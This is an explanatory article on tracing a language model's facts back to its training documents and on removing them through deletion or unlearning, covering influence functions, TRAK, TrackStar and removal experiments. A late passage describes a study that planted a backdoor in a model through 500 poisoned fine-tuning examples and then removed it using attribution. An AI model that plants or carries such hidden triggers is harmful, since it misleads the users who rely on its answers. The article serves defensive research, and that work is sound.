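# Removing knowledge from language models by tracing facts to training documents

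## Facts, training documents and two meanings of removal

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and it acquires facts in the process. For example, a good model continues "Claude Monet was born in" with "Paris". Fact tracing means finding the training documents responsible for a model's ability to state a given fact. Someone who wants a model without some piece of knowledge, such as a private address or a step in making a weapon, could trace the fact and delete those documents. Whether this removes the fact depends a good deal on how many ways the model could have learned it.

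Many training documents can support the fact that Monet was born in Paris. An encyclopedia states it outright, as do pages in French, Japanese and Persian. A biography may paraphrase it, calling the painter "a Parisian by birth". A museum catalogue may list his name and the years and places of his birth and death in a table row, with no sentence connecting them. Other documents only imply the fact when combined. For example, one page records that Monet was baptized as a baby at the church of Notre-Dame-de-Lorette, and another, about church architecture, places that church in Paris. Neither page gives his birthplace, but anyone who had read both would guess it correctly.

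*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "fact tracing", the task and its first benchmark. A model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says so, or infer it from a hint, such as a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu. The benchmark's set of real facts mostly credits only sentences that state the fact directly, so Akyürek and colleagues added a second set of invented facts about invented entities, for which nothing else in the data could reveal the answer.

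### What counts as knowing a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Claude Monet, place of birth, Paris). The triple does not depend on wording, so an English sentence, a Persian sentence and a table row can all express the same fact. To test a model, researchers turn the triple back into words.

One kind of test has the model complete a sentence. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) wrote a sentence pattern for each of 97 relations, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and checked whether the model's next words matched an accepted name for the answer. A model could continue with almost anything, so blind guessing scores close to 0%. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), scored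 32.4%. Some answers marked wrong were true but missing from the answer key. For Ricky Gervais's occupation, the model gave "actor" where the key had "comedian", and Gervais is both. Of the answers marked wrong that they examined, 28.5% had a training passage that supported them, and many of those were true alternatives like this one.

The other kind is multiple choice. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, gave each fact one right object and four wrong ones, so random guessing would score 20%. They put each candidate into the same sentence and computed the probability the model assigned to the result, adjusted for length and averaged over five phrasings. They took the highest-scoring candidate as the model's answer.

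The choice of the four wrong answers affects how easily a model can guess the right one. If an experimenter draws them at random from other people's birthplaces, a question about where Monet was born might offer Lima, Oslo, Tashkent and Boston alongside Paris, and a model can pick Paris from the French name alone. The name helps much less if the alternatives are Le Havre, Rouen, Giverny and Lyon. Oji and colleagues tested both kinds of alternatives, and they also gave the Persian questions to a model with no Persian training, which should have been guessing. It scored 26.0% with the hard alternatives and 31.4% with the random ones. The sensible baseline for a removal experiment is therefore the measured score of a model that could not have learned the material, which may be well above the 20% expected from chance.

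Monet is a difficult test case even with hard alternatives, because a model could answer "Paris" as the best guess for any French painter. Chang and colleagues describe this kind of guessing, such as favouring "English" for any question about a language. There is also no natural line between knowing and not knowing. Akyürek and colleagues ask whether a model knows an assertion if it produces it with 10% probability, and any test has to set an arbitrary threshold. Below, a model "knows" a fact if it passes such a test clearly more often than it would by guessing.

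### From a fact back to documents

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the long first stage of training. The training software goes through the whole document collection, has the model predict each next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve that prediction. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of the same process on a smaller, chosen set of texts, usually to adapt the model to a task. The finished parameters don't record which document caused which adjustment, so tracing a fact to its source means searching the collection, which in Chang and colleagues' case contains 365 million passages.

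Training-data attribution methods score training examples by their effect on a model's output, and fact tracing is one use of them. The best-known tool is the influence function, which estimates how an output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. It compares the gradient of the training example (the direction in which that example would push the parameters) with the gradient of the question, and corrects for curvature, meaning how steeply the model's error rises when the parameters move in each direction. Influence functions are attractive because they work from the finished model and require no retraining, though the result is only an estimate.

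The more direct method uses a datamodel, which *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) describes as a function that takes a list of training examples and predicts what a model trained on exactly that list would output. To build a basic one, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's outputs, and fit a weight to every example. This is infeasible for pretraining, which developers can barely afford to do once, and much of the research is about estimating the weights with less compute.

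A simpler alternative to these methods is BM25, a standard keyword-search score. It rates a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, so "Monet" counts for far more than "born". BM25 doesn't use the model, so it finds text that resembles the fact rather than text that influenced the model, and the two sets of documents can differ. When Chang and colleagues traced a model's answer that one person's native language was Dutch, the top-ranked passage said only that the person was born in Amsterdam. In this report, a fact's traced documents are those that an attribution or retrieval method ranks highest for it, whichever method is used.

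### Removing data and removing knowledge

The literature calls the documents to be removed the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. The surest way to undo the forget set's effect is to train a new model on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the standard for judging methods that use less compute, which alter the existing model instead. Retraining could produce a range of models, because the starting parameters and the order of the documents vary by chance, so these methods aim for a result within that range.

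Removing data means making the model match one retrained without it. Removing knowledge means making the model unable to produce the fact. People use "unlearning" for both, and two recent papers argue against this. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for matching the retrained model and give the other goals different names. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call the removal of data "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, including examples of it outside the forget set. The terms are still unsettled, but the difference between removing data and removing knowledge matters more than what each is called.

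Suppose ten thousand training documents give Monet's birthplace and a tracing method finds a hundred of them. A developer deletes the hundred and retrains from scratch. This removes the data perfectly, because the new model was never trained on those documents. But it still answers "Paris" when asked where Monet was born, because it learned the fact from the other 9,900. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that when a model would have handled the forget set (the data to be removed) just as well without training on it, leaving the original model unchanged is already close to a correct solution. Yoon and colleagues argue that a correctly unlearned model should be able to answer if the same information survives in documents the developer may keep.

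In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with exact wording instead of facts. They pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) whose second half the model could reproduce from the first. They deleted those passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The retrained models still completed about 40% of them word for word. The causes were mostly near-duplicates that differed by a few characters, shorter overlapping fragments, and sequences such as counting that any competent model can continue. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to around 1%.

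That second number is encouraging for anyone who wants to suppress a particular paragraph, but much less so for anyone who wants to remove a fact. A filter that looks for matching text can miss a paraphrase or translation of the deleted sentence about Monet's birthplace, because the two may share no run of words.

The opposite failure occurs when a model stops stating a fact but the forget set still influences its parameters. A developer can cause this by training the model to decline questions about Monet or by putting a filter in front of it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, classes such methods as suppression and presents them as the pragmatic choice because true removal is so hard. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, warn that what a method suppresses may remain recoverable. Suppression therefore removes neither the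 data's influence nor, in any robust sense, the knowledge.

Triantafillou and colleagues note that the two kinds of removal, matching the retrained model and removing the concept, are the same task if the forget set contains every training example of the concept. Fact tracing has to come close to that condition to work as a way of removing knowledge. This is hard for a fact, because somebody has to decide what counts as part of it. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget "Paris is the capital of France" may still place the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France. The page about Monet's baptism raises the same problem. Even with a complete list, a model trained on nothing about Monet's birth might guess "Paris". It would match the retrained model but still produce the fact.

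### Which removal each reason calls for

People ask for removal on grounds of privacy, copyright, error and hazard, and these do not all ask for the same thing.

Privacy law is mostly about records, so it points towards removing data. Article 17 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". Late in 2024 the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion on models built with unlawfully processed data. The law firm Fox Rothschild, in *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), summarises the remedies as ranging from a fine to erasing part of the dataset, all of it or the model itself, with the possibility of retraining as one consideration. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, add that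 where the complaint is lack of consent, it may not matter that the model can still infer things about the person from properly obtained data. But if someone worries that strangers can extract their phone number, deleting records resolves the problem only if it also removes the model's knowledge of the number.

Copyright is tied even more closely to the training documents. In the United States it protects expression but not facts, so a biographer may object to a model that reproduces a chapter on Monet but has no claim over Monet's birthplace. Deleting the chapter from the training data may still not prevent the model from producing a close copy. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures. It can draw something very like Mickey Mouse because the data included people's own photographs of the character.

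Whether removing documents corrects an error depends on how completely the affected documents can be identified. Triantafillou and colleagues treat mislabelled and outdated records as a data-removal problem, which is right if all the records can be listed. If one website wrongly listed Le Havre as Monet's birthplace and three hundred others copied it, deleting only the original would do little. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods designed for a complete list of corrupted data failed catastrophically when given only part of it.

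When the concern is a hazard, such as a model helping to build a weapon, the knowledge itself has to be removed, whichever document it came from. Lists of documents are weakest here because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, a model may assemble a dangerous answer from innocuous parts. Their example is a high-school chemistry curriculum, from which it is possible to derive formulas for toxic molecules. Deleting the whole curriculum would be far too broad.

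### From query to check

Put together, removal by fact tracing has five steps.

1. Query. The developer writes the fact as a prompt and an answer. The wording already matters: a keyword search for an English sentence will largely miss the Persian page.
2. Trace. An attribution method or BM25 scores the training documents and ranks them.
3. Select. Someone decides how far down the ranking to cut. A short list leaves carriers of the fact behind, and a long one takes out documents that taught the model other things.
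4. Delete or unlearn. The developer either deletes the selected documents and retrains, or updates the existing model to imitate that result. Attribution can help again here: Georgiev and colleagues use it to predict what a retrained model would output, and then fine-tune the existing model towards those predictions.
5. Check. For removal of data, the comparison is with a retrained model, or the best affordable stand-in for one. For removal of knowledge, the tester asks for the fact in other phrasings and other languages, and after some further training. Either way the tester also has to measure what else the model lost.

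Xu and colleagues divide removal into seven stages. They put maintenance after verification because a later update can bring the fact back. A deployed system may also store the fact outside the model, in a search index or a saved conversation, and changing the training data will not remove it from there.

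## What an attribution score predicts about removing documents

A developer who traces a fact and deletes the top-ranked documents is relying on the attribution scores to predict the effect. Influence functions make this prediction explicit, because each score estimates how much worse the model would do on a question if one document had been missing from training. These estimates are reliable only under conditions that large language models don't meet, and even perfect scores for single documents would be little help in predicting the effect of deleting all of them together.

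### The formula

Training minimises a loss, a number that is low when the model predicts a text well and high when it predicts it badly. For the question about Monet, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to "Paris". Let z be a training document, q the question with its answer, θ the model's parameters and L(z, θ) the loss on z. J(θ) is the average loss over all N training documents, and θ* is the setting of the parameters that minimises it. If the developer deletes z, the predicted change in the loss on q is:

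(1/N) · ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*)

The last factor is the document gradient, the direction of parameter change that makes the model worse at predicting z. Training on z pushes the parameters the opposite way, so without z they move along the gradient.

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes the curvature of the average loss. Deleting z barely moves the parameters in directions where the average loss rises steeply, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the other documents, but it moves them further in directions where the average loss is flat.

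The query gradient, ∇L(q, θ*), converts that shift in the parameters into a change in the answer. Even a large shift has no effect on "Paris" if it is at right angles to this gradient.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, derive the formula roughly as follows.

1. Deleting z means lowering its weight in the average from 1/N to zero. Call the reduction ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise J(θ) − ε·L(z, θ). At ε = 0 this is the original model, and at ε = 1/N it is the model without z.
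2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ(ε)) = ε·∇L(z, θ(ε)).
3. Differentiating both sides with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H · dθ/dε = ∇L(z, θ*). Hence dθ/dε = H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*).
4. Extending this rate of change in a straight line to ε = 1/N gives the parameters without z: θ* + (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*).
5. Multiplying the shift by the query gradient gives the predicted change in the loss on q.

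A positive result predicts that deleting the document would make the answer less likely, so the document supports the fact. Some papers use the opposite sign. A predicted rise of 0.01 in the loss, for example, would take the probability of "Paris" from 90% to about 89.1%. Step 4 can also be used to edit the parameters without retraining, as some unlearning methods do.

To check the formula, suppose the model is a single number, fitted to ten training numbers by minimising half the squared distance to each. The fitted model is their average, and H is 1. If five of the numbers are 10 and five are 30, the model is 20. The gradient for one of the 10s is 20 − 10 = 10, so the formula predicts that removing it will shift the model by 10/N = 1, to 21. This is close to the true average of the remaining nine numbers, 21.1.

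### What large networks break

The derivation assumes that the model has converged, because step 2 sets the gradient to zero. It also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, because otherwise H has no inverse in step 3. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that modern networks have many equally good optima and that training usually stops before reaching any of them, which leaves the formula undefined. To avoid this problem, researchers replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix with no negative curvature, and add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same method for large language models.

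Step 4 also requires the change in the data to be small and the loss to be close to quadratic, so that its curvature stays about the same as the parameters move. Removing one document among hundreds of millions is a small change, but removing every document about Monet may not be. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 64 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it in full.

Bae and colleagues measured how much each of these departures matters. They split the difference between an influence estimate and real retraining into five parts:

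- The warm-start gap arises because the formula describes a small move from the finished model, whereas real retraining starts from scratch and may settle somewhere else.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the parameters near their old values.
- The non-convergence gap arises because an unfinished model would have kept changing anyway, with or without the document.
- The linearization error comes from the straight line in step 4.
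- The solver error comes from approximating the inverse curvature.

For logistic regression, a simple model with a single optimum, all five gaps were essentially zero. In neural networks, the first three were the largest. The network most like a language model was a two-layer transformer trained on newspaper text. Its first three gaps, measured as the average distance between the networks' outputs, were 58, 31 and 62, compared with 5 for linearization and 3 for the solver.

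Bae and colleagues then asked what influence functions do estimate accurately, and proposed the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the finished parameters θˢ, it is the θ that minimises:

(1/N) · Σ D(outputs under θ, outputs under θˢ) − ε·L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training data, measured by the Bregman divergence D. The second rewards doing worse on z, and the third penalises moving the parameters. So the PBRF is the result of making the trained model slightly worse on one document while changing its other outputs and its parameters as little as possible.

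To compare it with retraining, they trained five image classifiers on a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and deleted twenty random examples one at a time. The table gives the correlation between the predicted change in test loss and the change under each of three procedures.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Training continued without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
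| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual correlations are noisy because each network had only twenty deletions, and the rank correlations with the PBRF are less uniform (0.52 to 0.99). But the columns still clearly differ. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than retraining, and that this is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents the PBRF as the remedy for the original formula's poor performance.

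It is much less reassuring for someone who wants to remove a fact. That person will train a new model, or try to imitate one, and has no reason to keep its outputs close to the old model's. The first column, which has the lowest correlations, is therefore the relevant one.

Part of the mismatch may come from chance in the retraining, because a single document's effect can easily be smaller than the difference between two runs on the same data. To measure such effects, *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 examples one at a time from a training set of only 1,024 text sequences and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. Nobody can do this for a full-sized language model, so the scores used to trace facts in such models have mostly not been checked directly.

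### Removing, reweighting and rewriting

A developer can also do several things to a document, and an estimate for one may not hold for another. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three quantities. Removal compares a model trained without the document to one trained with it. Reweighting is the rate at which the model changes when the document is counted very slightly more or less. Mixture replacement compares models trained on two different blends of data. A developer who deletes pages about Monet and fills the space with other text is doing mixture replacement, but the influence formula describes reweighting.

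Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested how much a ranking of training examples changes when they are ranked by the effect of giving them extra weight rather than removing them. They used logistic regression on 20,000 pictures of clothing, a model simple enough to compute each effect almost exactly, so poor approximation could not explain disagreements. For each query they ranked 1,000 training examples both ways and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.980 with a tiny extra weight and 0.771 with a weight ten thousand times larger. At the larger weight, the two top-5% lists shared only 59% of their members. In a small neural network trained on photographs, tau was close to zero (−0.052 and 0.060 for two weights).

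Other choices mattered even more. Some attribution methods leave out the inverse curvature and score a document by the effect of one training step on it. In the clothing experiment, the ranking from this method was almost unrelated to the ranking from the inverse-curvature formula, with a tau of 0.043. Ranking examples by their effect on the loss also gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on the raw score of the answer, with a tau of 0.408. So two methods can disagree about which documents taught the model that Monet was born in Paris even if neither has made an error.

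In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, the habit of declining questions that have no reliable answer, in four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions to pick the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to most encourage abstention and the 2.5% predicted to most discourage it. They then compared the effects of deleting these examples, doubling their weight, and rewriting their responses, retraining the models each time.

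Deleting or doubling examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, but rewriting them worked. Rewriting the examples that supposedly discouraged refusal as refusals raised the share of unanswerable questions that the 7-billion-parameter model declined from 46.9% to 63.3%. Rewriting random examples raised it to only 50.2%.

A repeat of the experiment tested refusal of harmful requests. On one benchmark, the unmodified model scored 0.792. Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal should have lowered this score, and deleting those that supposedly discouraged it should have raised the score, but both deletions lowered it to 0.784. Rewriting the encouraging examples as refusals raised the score to 0.880.

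These are behaviours rather than facts, and the difference matters here. Rewriting a page to say Monet was born in Lyon gives the model new evidence for a rival answer, while deleting the page only removes some of the evidence for the original one. Luo and colleagues found places in the data where changing what the examples teach has a large effect. The model may still have depended little on what those examples taught before, since plenty of others may teach the same thing.

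### Single documents and groups

Influence scores are additive, so the predicted effect of deleting a hundred documents is the sum of the predicted effects of deleting each one. This follows from the linear approximation in step 4. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) stresses that additivity is a property of the approximation, and that the effects need not add up when the model is actually retrained.

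The example with ten numbers already shows the problem. Deleting one of the 10s is predicted to raise the average by 1, so deleting all five should raise it from 20 to 25. The remaining numbers actually average 30. The prediction is half the true effect because the deleted group was half of the data, even though the loss is exactly quadratic and the model has fully converged.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found the same bias in real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups of related examples in each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Summed influence ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but generally underestimated how much removing a group changed the predictions. They also constructed artificial data in which the predicted and actual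 effects had opposite signs, so good rankings are not guaranteed.

For k copies of one training point, they derived a correction that approximates the effect of removal by dividing the summed influence by 1 − kc, where c is one copy's share of the curvature in its own direction. In the ten-number example, c is 1/10 and k is 5, so the correction doubles the estimate and gives the right answer. The correction is largest when few similar examples remain after the deletion, as when a developer deletes every document that carries a fact.

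Heo and colleagues add a term for the interaction between each pair of examples in the group. On six combinations of dataset and small model, this raised the rank correlation between predicted effects and those measured by actual group retraining by up to 0.67. A simple model of redundancy suggests that pairwise terms may not be enough for a fact that appears in dozens of documents.

### A toy model of redundancy

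Suppose a model has a 10% chance of learning a fact from each training document that states it, independently of the other documents. If n documents state the fact, the chance that the model learns it from none of them is 0.9ⁿ. Its recall, the chance that it can state the fact after training, is therefore 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With 50 documents, recall is about 99.5%.

| Documents deleted | Documents left | Recall |
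|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 49 | 99.4% |
| 25 | 25 | 92.8% |
| 40 | 10 | 65.1% |
| 45 | 5 | 41.0% |
| 49 | 1 | 10.0% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% |

Deleting one document causes a drop of about 0.06 percentage points. Fifty such drops add up to less than 3 points, yet deleting all fifty documents causes a drop of 99.5. The rate of change that an influence function measures here is 0.054 points per document, very close to the true single-document effect of 0.057, so estimation error doesn't explain the gap. Each score is small because the model could still learn the fact from the other 49 documents, which the developer is about to delete as well.

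In this model, adding the exact interaction between every pair of documents helps only a little, raising the predicted total from 3 points to about 11. The rest comes from interactions among sets of three or more documents.

Datamodels do somewhat better, because they are fitted to models trained on random subsets of the data, which already lack many of the other supporting documents. If each subset contains half the data, removing one of the fifty documents has an average effect of 0.8 points. The fifty effects sum to about 40 points, still less than half the true effect of removing all fifty. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that the average effect of deleting a group is the sum of the single effects plus a residual. With this much redundancy, the residual is larger than the sum.

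The table also shows roughly how complete a trace has to be. If a method finds and removes 40 of the 50 documents, the model still recalls the fact about two times in three. To push recall below 50%, the developer can leave at most six documents, however many there were to begin with. If ten thousand documents give Monet's birthplace, the trace has to find 9,994 of them, even though each one's effect is far too small to measure. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) confirms that redundancy makes attribution less accurate.

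*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about a long document they are given. Experiments are much easier to run in this setting because hiding a passage requires no retraining. In 41 to 56% of the cases tested, hiding one passage left the answer correct, which made that passage look unnecessary, but hiding every statement of the fact changed the answer.

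### What the toy model leaves out

Real documents differ in how well they teach a model a fact. A clear sentence in an encyclopedia may teach it far better than a row in a museum catalogue. If the model learns the fact mostly from a few pages, finding and removing those pages would do more to remove the fact than the table suggests.

Documents can also depend on each other. The record of Monet's baptism and the page that places the church in Paris are useful only together. If a model learned his birthplace from that pair alone, deleting either page would remove the fact. Each page's score would then equal the effect of deleting both, and the sum of the scores would be twice that effect. Because redundancy makes the sum too small instead, there is no general correction factor.

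A model may also need to see a fact many times before it can state it, and a test may still count the fact as known after much of the supporting text is gone. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes cases where filtering the data weakened a model's strong preference for the right answer but left it clearly positive, so the test counted the item as learned both before and after. In such cases, a developer could delete a lot of text and see no change in the test score.

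Thresholds can also help the developer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 contained a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model answer wrongly when a certain phrase appears. The rule worked 80.9% of the time. They then deleted the 500 examples that their best attribution method ranked highest and trained again. About 84% of those were backdoor examples, so roughly 80 stayed in the data. The rule then worked only 5.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% when they deleted all 500 backdoor examples. The toy model would have predicted almost no change with 80 examples left. But the result may not apply to a fact like Monet's birthplace, which has been repeated for years in encyclopedias, catalogues and translations. The backdoor was a new and arbitrary rule that the model met only in a short round of fine-tuning, in examples that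 shared the same trigger wording.

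## Tests of whether traced documents are the ones that matter

The documents that state a fact overlap less than one might expect with the documents the model learned it from. Keyword search is usually better than gradient-based methods at finding statements of a fact, but deleting the documents that the best gradient-based methods rank highest harms the model's answers more. Even after the most effective deletions so far, models still answered many of the questions correctly.

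### Finding statements of a fact

FTRACE, the benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues published in 2022, takes its real facts from encyclopedia abstracts in which each sentence is labeled with the facts it states. They created 1.56 million training examples by hiding the subject or object of a fact, then fine-tuned a model to fill in the blanks. The test questions covered 31,479 facts and came from LAMA, an older dataset that states each fact in a template sentence. On average, 83 training examples stated the fact behind each question.

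The pretraining data for their model, mT5-base, included Wikipedia. If the model could answer a question before fine-tuning, it hadn't learned the answer from the fine-tuning examples. They therefore tested the tracing methods on questions that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

Scoring every training example would have taken too much compute, so each method ranked a shortlist. It contained all the examples that stated the fact, BM25's top 100, 100 random examples with the same answer, and 100 other random examples. This made the task easier for the gradient methods, because far fewer wrong documents could outrank the right ones. It didn't help BM25, because its top 100 were all on the list.

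The main measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct document, averaged over the questions. A method scores 1 if it always ranks a correct document first, and 0.5 if its highest-ranked correct document is always second. BM25 scored 0.78. TracIn, which compares the gradients of the document and the question at several points in training, scored 0.49. It did better (0.62) with gradients from pretraining, before the model was trained on any of the fine-tuning examples. Much of its success may therefore have come from matching similar text.

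The invented facts gave the opposite result. Each stated a relation between two entities, as in "entity-3300 was written in entity-CMXCVII". Each entity had four names, in Arabic and Roman numerals, and the relations had several wordings, so a question and a relevant document often shared few words. TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. Of TracIn's top ten documents, 99.5% stated the fact, compared with 52% of BM25's.

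Less shared wording is one reason for the reversal. Another is what Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. If a model already predicts a text well, the gradient of that text is close to zero and gives a gradient method little information. The model started with no information about the invented entities, so it was not saturated. But the facts that people want to remove are mostly real, and BM25 has kept its advantage on real facts. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on FTRACE's real facts with newer models. For Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, BM25 put 78% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while the best gradient method put 23% there.

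### Deleting the documents and retraining

All these scores rest on the assumption that a document stating a fact is what taught it to the model. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested this by deleting documents. Their method, also called TRAK, compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers, corrects for curvature, and averages the scores over several models. On FTRACE's ranking test, with a smaller version of mT5, TRAK scored 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25.

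The removal test had four steps:

1. They chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.
2. They took the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact, merged the lists, and deleted the resulting 17,914 examples, about 1.1% of the training data.
3. They went back to the pretrained model, fine-tuned it on the remaining examples, and asked the 50 questions again. They averaged the results over eight such models.
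4. They did the same with BM25's top 500 for each fact (18,146 examples in all) and with every example labelled as stating one of the 50 facts (10,780).

Deleting the examples TRAK selected lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points, compared with 10 for BM25's selection and 12 for the labelled examples. With every labelled statement of these facts deleted, the model could still answer about 88% of the questions.

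Park and colleagues offer several explanations. The labels may have missed some statements of the facts. The model may also combine facts from different documents, as with the two pages about Monet's baptism. Or it may learn a pattern, such as that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian, and infer that a person from Korea is Korean.

Pretraining is another possible explanation. Akyürek and colleagues had warned that a model may be very close to the right answer before fine-tuning, even if it gets the question wrong. In that case, fine-tuning supplies only the last bit of evidence, and the rest comes from pretraining text, which the removal test doesn't remove.

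The size of the falls also depends on the baseline. Park and colleagues measured them from 100%, because the original model had answered all 50 questions correctly. But retrained models vary by chance, and a new one may miss some of those questions even when trained on the same data. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a control that kept all the data, and it answered only 86% of the questions correctly. If Park and colleagues' models varied as much, chance could account for the falls of 10 and 12 points. TRAK's fall would shrink to about 20 points, which is still a clear effect.

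### Documents that influence the answer without stating it

Deleting documents and retraining is feasible for a model with 300 million parameters. It was impractical for Chang and colleagues, who wanted to trace facts in an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on 160 billion tokens. They instead measured the effect of adding a document, using what they call a tail-patch test. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each of 5,415 facts.

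The tracing method TrackStar builds on TRAK. It rescales all gradients to the same length, so that passages with unusually large gradients don't rank at the top for every question. It also gives less weight to whatever the test questions have in common, such as their template wording. The compressed gradients for the whole corpus take up 87 terabytes.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average tail-patch change in the answer's probability |
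|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer two and a half times as much. In a smaller search over 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the top ten sentences TrackStar retrieved had more effect than sentences labelled as stating the fact (0.90 points against 0.52).

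That smaller search also showed how much the earlier scores had depended on shortlists. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it a few hundred candidates per question, as in the earlier experiments, but 0.001 when it ranked all 19.6 million sentences. They traced most of this failure to two details of TRAK's scoring that TrackStar changes, so the failure doesn't apply to gradient methods in general. But a developer searching a real corpus has no shortlist, and good results on one may not carry over to the full corpus.

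Many of the passages that TrackStar ranked first don't state the fact being traced. For the birthplace of Jean-Baptiste Forest, which is Paris, the top passage was about a different Jean-Baptiste, who had turned a Stanley Kubrick film into animated GIFs. For the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, it was about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the person Disneyland is named after, it explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. These passages could plausibly help a model guess the answer, by linking French names to Paris or by showing what an answer to such a question looks like. Others look like noise, such as the advertisement for a podcast about comics that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

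When a fact's subject and object occurred together in 100 to 1,000 passages of the corpus, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% at least partly matched one of the names. TrackStar also got better at finding statements of facts as the models grew and trained on more text. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact and less on guesswork. If this trend continues, tracing should become more useful for finding statements of a fact, though it may still miss most of them.

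A tail-patch result is weaker evidence about deletion than a removal test. If ten thousand documents say that Monet was born in Paris, training on one of them again may slightly raise the probability the model gives to that fact, even though deleting the document would have changed nothing. Conversely, the model may have learned a fact from a document early on, but training on it again may have little effect because the model already predicts the fact well. In Chang and colleagues' results, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by only 0.69 points for facts the model got right, which are the ones someone would want to remove, compared with 1.42 points for facts it got wrong.

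The test also favours gradient methods, because a score like TrackStar's is close to an estimate of what one training step on the passage would do. A good tail-patch score therefore mainly confirms that TrackStar can predict that effect. It doesn't show what the model would have learned without the passage, let alone without all ten.

### What repetition does to tracing

Real text makes it hard to tell why a tracing method fails, because repetition, wording and the model's earlier knowledge all vary at once. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues introduced the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which varies these factors separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts that it could learn only from the documents they gave it.

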